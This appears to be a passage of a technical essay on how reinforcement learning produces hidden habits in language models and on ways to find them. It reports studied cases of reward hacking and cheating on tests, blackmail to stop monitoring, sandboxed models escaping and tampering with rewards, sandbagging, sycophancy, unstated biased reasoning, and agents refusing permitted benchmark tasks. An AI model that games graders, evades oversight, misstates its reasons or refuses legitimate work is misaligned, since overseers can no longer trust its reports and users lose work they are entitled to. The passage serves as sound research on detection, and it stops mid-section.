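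Over-optimising a reward model lowers the quality of the graded work, but learning to game tests can also affect behaviour outside programming. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took a pretrained model, gave it hints about how to game tests and trained it on some of the automatically graded programming tasks that the company really uses for reinforcement learning. According to the company's summary, quoted in the commentary *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, other bad behaviours appeared "at the exact point the model learned to reward hack". The model began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with people who had harmful aims, pretend to be aligned and sabotage research.

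In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their environment contained 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would normally fail. The system prompt hinted at ways around the tests. They trained five copies of the model with GRPO for 24 steps. By the end, the copies that learned to game the tests did so almost every time.

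They measured misalignment with a set of automated conversations and two workplace simulations. In one simulation, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could falsely accuse a colleague of breaking financial rules so that the firm would expand its AI trading programme. Misalignment rose as the model began to game the tests. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to do so, or in a version of the environment with its weaknesses repaired.

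Inoculation, here a training prompt that presented gaming as acceptable, again limited the wider effect. Llama learned to game but scored about as low for misalignment as models that had never learned to. Two runs could therefore have the same reward and the same rate of gaming when only one was broadly misaligned, and counting gamed answers would not show which.

Riché and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues' inoculation prompts reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. Golechha, Black and Bloom carried out another replication at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. But Jose and Stastny note that it found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

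Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the reassuring message before reinforcement learning, by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when the researchers argued against that view, and it learned to game the tests faster. But wider misalignment was worse, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. A model's descriptions of a behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how further training in that behaviour will generalise.

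Broad misalignment may take longer to appear in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that it appeared in substantially fewer steps with fine-tuning. When the researchers varied the proportion of incorrect code in the training mixture, scores on a test for code vulnerabilities rose above their normal level before the broader measures did. Testing for such vulnerabilities may therefore give some warning of broader misalignment, though the lead was slight.

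### Gaming that stayed close to graded tasks

Anthropic found a different pattern in August 2026. Qi and colleagues trained an Opus-class model, one of the company's large models, on 80 real environments with known flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that monitoring had caught models gaming some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be gamed.

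The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its restricted environment, attacked internal and outside computer systems, and tampered with its own reward function. Another language model simulated the results of every command, so no real system was at risk. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic's summary gives no rates, so it is better evidence that there was a difference than of how large it was.

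However, Qi and colleagues found that the model behaved no worse than the ordinary one when no tests or graders were involved. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted encouragement to escape onto the internet. It became willing to do such things when the researchers told it that its response would be graded and made the grader visible. Anthropic reports that, to satisfy a grader, it would even give advice on making bioweapons. The misbehaviour could therefore be extremely serious yet limited to one kind of situation.

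The 2025 and 2026 studies used different starting models, environments and tests, so their results aren't necessarily opposites. The 2025 study began with a pretrained model, which had not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Dubiński and colleagues note that the 2025 study also found misalignment only in some contexts after that model was later trained on human preferences. A visible grader in the 2026 study may work like the mention of a class or a fishing trip, as a cue that the situation resembles training. Another possibility is that gaming makes sense as part of the exercise, much as insecure code does in a lesson, so learning it is less likely to make a model malicious elsewhere. An experiment that changed only the starting model would help to decide between these explanations.

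Developers can also train such a boundary deliberately. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests when they were written in plain language. After 60 steps, the share of rewritten requests that received a seriously harmful answer had risen from 8% to 82%, while the share for plain requests had barely changed. Harmful answers also became somewhat more common when requests were rewritten as code, so the boundary wasn't exact. The plain requests gave the model evidence about where to stop, which Betley and colleagues' data lacked.

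In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the same model on programming environments that could be gamed. They then evaluated it on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by gaming the tests or writing special cases for them. The pass rate on one set rose from 3% to 38%. The average is informative here because the model had no honest way to pass, whereas on ordinary tasks the same increase could have meant that it had become a better programmer.

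Training the model beforehand to follow written rules, one of which forbade gaming evaluations, didn't stop it from learning to game them. But on single-turn writing tasks, unlike the programming environments, the rule-trained models gamed the grading less often than gpt-oss-20b did. How much of what a model learned carries over to a new task depends on that task as well as on the reward the model reached in training.

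Anthropic has also encountered reward gaming outside experiments. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model also kept adding disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared and changed the training environments.

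In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults that included gaming, broken tasks and incorrect settings. Automated monitors had already caught some of these environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the environments in training.

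## The goblin and flattery episodes at OpenAI

Anthropic's monitors caught some reward gaming because they were set up to detect it. OpenAI had no test for frequent mentions of goblins or for flattery, and both habits reached ChatGPT users.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, the company's models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. Many bugs make an evaluation score fall or a training metric spike, which points developers to a particular change, but OpenAI says this one "crept in subtly".

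### Counting two words

After the launch, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for specific verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

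When a rare word becomes more common, KL barely changes, but counting the responses that contain the word can reveal the increase clearly. OpenAI published only relative increases, so suppose that one response in 5,000 contained "goblin" before the launch. A 175% rise would take the count in a million responses from 200 to 550, while chance alone would typically change a count of 200 by only about 14.

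### From the word to the reward

A few months later, OpenAI and its users noticed a much larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time the company looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which changed the model's style through a system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt told the model to be a playful, wise mentor who could discuss weighty subjects without becoming too serious. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

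The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but mentions of goblins had also been increasing from one model to the next, so the investigators suspected that training was also a cause. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because a request for a fantasy story might produce both more goblins and different scores.

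The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score outputs with the creature words higher. That percentage shows how consistent the preference was across datasets, but not how large it was.

Even a small reward preference for goblins can affect training. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, but suppose it was GRPO. If seven of eight answers to a prompt score 0.70 and the eighth, which mentions a goblin, scores 0.72, the mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation is 0.0066, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of 2.65. It would get the same advantage with a score of 0.90, because GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Real answers also differ in quality, which would weaken the effect. If every answer came to mention goblins, the mean reward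 would rise from 0.70 to 0.72, which would look like slight progress on the reward curve.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a controlled experiment. A model trained with a grader that had a planted word preference learned to exploit that preference, and the reward kept rising while a score without the bias stalled or fell.

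### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned the creatures without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the investigators tracked how often it did so during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions went from 1% to 4% of samples with the prompt, they might go from 0.01% to about 0.04% without it.

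We would expect this if training raised the word's raw score by the same amount whatever the prompt, because adding a constant to a rare token's score multiplies its probability. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. The evidence is consistent with that, but OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in training could have raised both rates.

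Growth in the released models was much less even. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for the Nerdy personality, 737% for Quirky and 265% for Friendly, and fell for Efficient and Professional. These figures don't directly contradict OpenAI's transfer test, because they compare finished models and the test followed samples during training. They do suggest that the prompt affects how much of a learned habit users see, as it did with misalignment in the models trained on insecure code.

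Reused training data probably spread the habit further. Developers often fine-tune a model on text that earlier models wrote. If some rewarded answers mention goblins, the model writes about goblins more often, and some of that text then goes into the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce this text, so it can learn the habit even if no grader rewards it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

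### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's responses dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the investigators found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even with Nerdy responses excluded. That supports the idea that the mentions no longer depended on the prompt, though it doesn't show how much came from the reward and how much from the reused text.

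Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the company published the prompt, which contained this instruction twice, before it explained the reason.

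### Where a count can fail

Even a search for a specific word can miss a model's habit of using it if the prompts don't elicit that habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes how its author spent about an hour looking for goblins in several GPT models, just before OpenAI published its explanation. Asked ten times for a creature whose name starts with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned a goblin. The author took these results as evidence against training as the cause.

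But most of these prompts asked for a single word, and the habit appeared mainly in metaphors. Ten answers are also too few, since a word that occurs in one response in 100 has a 90% chance of appearing in none of them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* itself quotes a post from Arena, a site where people compare models. Arena had plotted the use of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" over time in its own traffic and agreed that the phenomenon was real. This independently supports the habit's existence, but not OpenAI's explanation of its cause.

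A text search works only because the habit involves particular words. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the episode, argues that most such side effects will be harder to spot. Its examples are a change in how often a model calls tools, a preference for certain formatting, and a decline in how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also says that rewards probably spread outside their intended setting much more often than the publicised cases suggest. This is plausible, but nobody can estimate the true rate from one case that people happened to notice.

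Counts also need a baseline. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs, so a technical term isn't a tic just because it is common. The paper also recommends recording exactly which model produced the text. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version three days after release but kept the name that developers use to access it, so comparing that month's outputs by name would have mixed two models.

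### A flattering update that users preferred

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 was harder to judge, because it scored well on some of the company's metrics. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call such excessive agreement or approval sycophancy.

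The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

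A simplified calculation shows how small changes could tip the balance. Let w be the share of the total reward that comes from user ratings:

$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight w of 0.3 and the main signal has the remaining 0.7, the honest answer gets the higher total reward, 0.71 to 0.69. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then favours flattery, and the total reward still rises as the model learns to flatter.

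*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives another account of the release, based on a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In their account, the successful candidate was called HH internally. The table combines their reporting with OpenAI's.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
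|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users | HH was among the best candidates |
| A/B tests with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred HH and were likelier to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it was slightly off |

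The A/B tests, which gave different users different versions, measured a real preference for HH. But thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so the tests shared one of the biases they needed to detect. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people, described in Wu, Li and colleagues' review, support this reading. Validating advice made participants less willing to repair conflicts with others, yet they trusted and liked the validating assistants more.

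The same review helps explain why ordinary evaluations could look good. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but their standard benchmark scores stayed intact. OpenAI's offline tests did not measure sycophancy, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

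Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned the company. OpenAI says they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the warning sounds much more specific in the newspaper's account. OpenAI acknowledges that it chose the positive test results over the testers' doubts and calls this the wrong decision. On his blog, Willison (2025) considers that the biggest mistake.

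OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, complaints and internal signals had led it to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. That version, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. The reporters say OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

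### A score for flattery

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users try new versions before release.

A sycophancy test is harder to build than a word count. A model can endorse a dangerous plan without stock praise, or repeat "great question" while correcting the user. Wu, Li and colleagues explain that the evaluator has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

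By August 2025, OpenAI had a way to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's responses in conversations that resembled real ones. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and two GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the improvement on the fixed conversations is weaker evidence than it would be from a test that played no part in training. The results from real traffic are more convincing, although the system card doesn't say whether the same kind of grader produced them. *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that less blatant flattery is an improvement, but warns that training against it could eventually make it too subtle for people to notice.

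OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o release that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its checks before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance and used it to compare the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an October update.

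## Reading individual traces

OpenAI could count goblins because a researcher had already noticed the word in a few replies. When nobody knows what to count, someone has to read the model's outputs first. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) sets out a procedure based on current practice at government institutes and research groups. People read some traces to see what the model does, define precise categories from what they noticed, and count those categories in a larger set. Dubois and colleagues warn that researchers are often tempted to skip the reading, and that reading alone can't establish how common a behaviour is.

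### Choosing what to read

A developer who wants to know what training changed needs traces from the starting model, the finished model and several checkpoints in between, because habits can appear and then fade during training. Under correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose sharply and then declined, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have hidden much of the change. Every checkpoint should answer the same prompts, since otherwise differences in the outputs may only reflect differences in the prompts.

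Random sampling shows how common a behaviour is. If 3 of 100 random traces contain a false claim to have run a test, the true rate probably lies between 0.6% and 8.5%. Targeted sampling finds more oddities per hour of reading. Training metrics can help with this because a developer can sort the individual values before averaging them. A single memorised training example barely moves mean loss, but it would come first in a list sorted by change in loss.

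When a batch contains a response that was once one in a million but has become common, sorting by KL also puts it at the top of the list. Many high KL values will come from harmless changes in wording, as they did in self-distillation. Sorting by reward puts the best solutions and the most successful cheating at the top together, so the reader has to tell them apart.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading traces that barely passed or failed, runs that hit a token limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. None of these samples shows how common a behaviour is overall. If 40 of the 100 highest-scoring traces in a run of 100,000 game the tests, the overall rate could be 40% or 0.04%.

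### Comparing, naming and counting

A model samples its tokens at random, so its answers to the same prompt vary. A reader who compares one answer from before training with one from after will see differences that training didn't cause. A better test uses several answers from each model, shown in shuffled, unlabeled pairs. A reader who picks out the trained model's answer in 15 of 20 pairs has found a real difference, since guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time.

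*You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, a practitioner's guide by Auriel, gives a checklist for reading each trace. It covers whether the model earned its score, where it hesitated or went in circles, and whether a person could have solved the task with the same information. If a person couldn't, the fault is in the training environment, and more training will only make the model worse. In Auriel's example, an agent had to fix an error about slashes in variable names. After 185 messages, its code passed all the tests the agent had written but failed the project's own tests.

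After reading, the developer writes down categories and counts them in fresh traces. Counting in the same traces would overstate how common the categories are, because people notice whatever happens to be frequent in the sample they read. Suppose a model has 50 unrelated habits, each in 2% of its traces. In a sample of 100, there is a 54% chance that at least one habit appears six or more times, which is at least three times its true rate. A reader would naturally notice that habit and would need a new sample to estimate its rate correctly.

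Fresh samples are also the main protection against selective reading, in which people find what they expected. Dubois and colleagues recommend that the people who label traces not know what result the researcher hopes for. They also recommend using individual traces to illustrate a finding but never as the basis for it.

### How many traces are enough

If a behaviour appears in a share p of traces, the chance that a random sample of n traces contains at least one example is

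$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of traces, someone who reads a sample of 100 has a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance takes 2,995 traces, or about 4,700 if the reader needs to see the behaviour twice before suspecting a habit. If a sample of 100 contains no examples, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Measuring a change takes large samples too. If training raises a behaviour from 1% to 2% of traces, a developer needs about 2,300 traces from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

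Auriel takes about 90 minutes to read ten traces. At that speed, 2,995 traces would take almost 450 hours, or 11 working weeks. Common faults take much less time to find. A fault that affects a tenth of traces has a 95% chance of appearing within the first 29, which take a little over four hours to read.

### Language models as readers

For larger samples, researchers use language models to read the traces. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, helps users refine a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed rule that a language model judge applies to each trace. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a common use in which a language model answers the same question about each trace separately, and the answers are then grouped, for example by root cause. Inspect Scout, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs, runs scanners on thousands of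 traces in parallel. Each scanner uses a text search or a language model to give part of a trace a label, count or score.

After models did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, Dubois and colleagues read some low-scoring traces. They found that some models had declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few of these cases but missed refusals that were worded differently, so they built a scanner that used a language model to sort traces into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

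They compared the scanner's results with a researcher's labels on 400 traces. On the simple question of whether a model had refused, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of the scanner's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases it flags. During the comparison, the researchers also found models that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, so they added this behavior to their definition of an indirect refusal.

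Such findings change how a score should be interpreted. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Wynne and Ududec of UK AISI examined 6,390 traces and found that one model had used the answer-submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of tasks. Its pass rate alone would have made it look less capable.

METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, assembled 10,919 traces to test how well judges detect reward hacking and sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance (METR, 2025). The best judges rated a random bad trace as more suspicious than a random harmless one 96% of the time for reward hacking and 91% for sandbagging. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless traces, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones. The sandbagging result may be optimistic because METR found no natural cases and had to prompt a model to sandbag, which often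 made the sandbagging obvious.

A false alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when the behaviour is rare. If 0.1% of 100,000 traces show the behaviour, a judge that catches 85% of those 100 traces will also flag 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 is correct. The judge still reduces the number of traces to read to about a twentieth, which may be enough if people check every flag.

The same errors can disguise a change between checkpoints. If the behaviour doubles from 1% to 2% of traces, this judge's flags rise only from 5.8% to 6.6%. Developers can correct for this if they know the false alarm rate f and the recall s:

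$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-f}{s-f}$$

With flags at 6.6%, this gives (0.066 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 2%.

Recall is the harder of the two to measure, because someone has to search the traces that the judge didn't flag. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) checked Docent's flags by hand for three categories and found that 87%, 94% and 100% were correct, in samples of 31 to 49 traces. The 100% figure came from 31 traces, so the true figure could be as low as 91%. The study didn't measure missed cases, because finding them in such long traces is much more work. METR checked some traces in which it had detected no bad behaviour, and estimates that 6% of the unchecked ones have the wrong label.

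Using several judges helps somewhat. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has three models review each trace for cheating and averages their confidence. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, two models agreed closely on one category, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But models can make the same mistake. Dubois and colleagues report that judges sometimes favour longer outputs or outputs from similar models, and sometimes report things that aren't in the trace. They recommend making the judge cite the relevant passage and retesting the judge whenever its underlying model changes.

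Some disagreements arise because the category itself is hard to define. The speaker in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, notes that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy. For categories like this, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters, since with one rater, the judge would learn only that person's opinion.

### Two ways to condense a game of Diplomacy

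Some traces are so long that even language models work from condensed versions. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) compared two ways to condense them. The traces came from using GRPO to train Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. Two runs of 25 steps produced 6,400 traces of about 50,000 tokens each. The model improved in only one of the runs.

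In the first method, a language model summarized each trace in about 10,000 tokens. For each training step, it then condensed 36 of these summaries into one of the same length. A stronger model read the final summaries and proposed hypotheses about how play had changed. Each final summary covered about 1.8 million tokens of play, so it had to omit most details.

The second method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as royal titles. Yan and colleagues ran the trained model's traces through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and analysed that model's activations with an existing autoencoder of about 262,000 features. They looked for features that became more or less active over training, had a language model describe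 each one, and grouped related features.

The summaries showed strategy, including alliances against Germany, more aggressive diplomacy and fewer mistakes with tools. The features also revealed smaller habits that were mostly absent from the summaries. The model, which played France, increasingly spoke as Napoleon. It also issued ultimatums, switched languages and corrected itself mid-thought.

To test the hypotheses, three experts judged whether each was helpful and easy to apply. Language models also guessed which of two 250-token extracts came from early in training and which from late, with and without the hypothesis as a hint.

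| Source of hypothesis | Experts: helpful | Experts: easy to apply | Hint significantly improved guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 21% |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 45% |

The experts liked the summaries' hypotheses best, but those hypotheses did worst in the test, so a convincing story drawn from reading traces may still be wrong. However, the test put the summaries at a disadvantage, because a short extract rarely shows a strategy that unfolds over a whole game. It is also unclear which hypotheses make up the 21% and 45%, since all nine examples the paper lists for summaries and single features have p-values above 0.05.

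In a similar test with 32 people, a hint about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and one about imperial roleplay raised it by 35. A hint about foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because some of the extracts contained no foreign words. The only hypothesis from the summaries that helped was the growing focus on Germany. Each figure is based on only about 15 answers, since the 277 responses were spread over 18 hypotheses.

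Yan and colleagues also added ten feature-based hypotheses to the prompt of an untrained model. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, with a reported p-value of 0.006. The paper describes ten games with the hints and ten without, but the reported statistics match 20 games of each kind. With ten of each, the p-value would be slightly above 0.05, so the improvement is less certain than it looks.

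From step 6, a classifier using 20 features could also identify which run a trace came from, although the reward curves were indistinguishable until step 9. Most of the signal came from one feature, for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. The model in the failed run never learned to do this. Once someone knew that, counting calls to the tool would presumably have given the same warning. With only two runs, the result doesn't show how often an early difference in features predicts failure.

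The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during certain phases, and the traces also showed that the model had learned to send duplicate messages. It had begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary as well, although these earned nothing. A text search confirmed both habits. The reward curve could not have revealed the diary habit, and a developer looking only for ways to earn extra reward would have had no reason to check the diary.

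### One model with three time horizons

Reading traces can also change a headline number. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

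METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

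| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose the model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below, at or above 16 hours for the same behaviour. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

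METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its usual method may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Undetected cheating would make the estimate too high. The traces show what the model did in each run, but not what it would have done if cheating had been impossible. To find that out, METR would have to repair the tasks and run them again.

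### Biased loans with respectable reasons

A trace can also leave out the real reason for a decision. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO to assess loan applications. The model had to write out its reasoning before approving or rejecting each loan. The reward favoured approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, but the prompt only asked the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay.

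After about 150 steps, the model had learned the rule. On 2,000 new applications, 99.5% of its decisions followed nationality, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The share of answers that mentioned nationality barely changed, from 42.8% before training to 43.9% after, and most of these mentions only repeated the applicant's details.

Two applications for a 65-year-old administrator differed only in nationality. In both, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model wrote that this was a minor concern for the Canadian, but for the American it wrote that the risk of default was relatively high and added a concern about retirement. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a person could read hundreds of these traces without noticing the bias.

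The study then tested whether the written reasoning affected the decision. It took 1,200 traces that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt and kept the reasoning fixed. About 85% of decisions stayed the same. The decisions therefore mostly followed the written reasoning, which nationality had influenced.

A commenter objected that the model might immediately choose its answer from the nationality, write an excuse, and then read the answer back from the excuse. The study's author agreed that this was probably happening. When the author let the model add to the fixed reasoning, the share of unchanged decisions fell to 75%.

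Reading applications in matched pairs would have exposed the bias, and so would calculating a separate approval rate for each nationality. Half of the applicants were Canadian, so the overall approval rate would be close to 50%, which would not look suspicious, but the separate rates would be near 100% and zero. Both checks require someone to suspect nationality. Each application had only seven attributes, so a developer could test them all, but nobody has a complete list of what might influence a model in ordinary conversation.

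The result may not apply to more complicated behaviour. The study used one small chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from giving nationality as a reason. It cites Baker and colleagues, who found that advanced reasoning models usually state their plans when they learn complex ways to game coding tasks. A model can apply a rule about nationality without intermediate steps, but it may need to write out a plan for a complicated exploit.

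In METR's tests, access to the model's reasoning text mattered little for detecting reward hacking, because the hack is visible in the code. It mattered much more for detecting sandbagging, which often leaves no sign in the final output. Sandbagging is therefore harder to detect if the model doesn't write down its intentions.

A judge can also overestimate a model's honesty. In another version of the loan experiment, the model learned to approve only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. The model often discussed income, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, counted that as stating the real reason. But the model called a surplus of $90 too small to support a loan and a deficit of $940 not significant. The judge couldn't detect this contradiction because it read one trace at a time.

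### Prompts that never trigger the behaviour

The sampling formula assumes that the prompts can bring out the behaviour. If a model is misaligned only when someone mentions a fishing trip, a million traces about road trips won't reveal it. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. For example, Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour in agents, exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark".

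One option is to read traces from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 traces of people working with coding agents. Such traces avoid the problem of models recognising a test, and they contain requests that evaluators might not think to write. But they come too late to prevent any harm they record, and developers have to remove personal information before analysing them.

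During reinforcement learning, developers can read the training rollouts, which show what the model does in the situations where it earns reward. Reading them would catch much of the gaming that begins in those situations, but not a habit that appears only in others. Developers can also vary one detail of a prompt at a time to look for cues that trigger such a habit, though they can test only the cues they think of. METR accepts that some kinds of sandbagging probably can't be detected from traces, which is one reason researchers also examine a model's activations.

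## Looking at activations and training data

Fine-tuning may change a model's activations even on prompts that don't trigger a hidden behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the changes on the first few tokens of unrelated web text can be enough to show what a model was fine-tuned on.

### Subtracting one model from another

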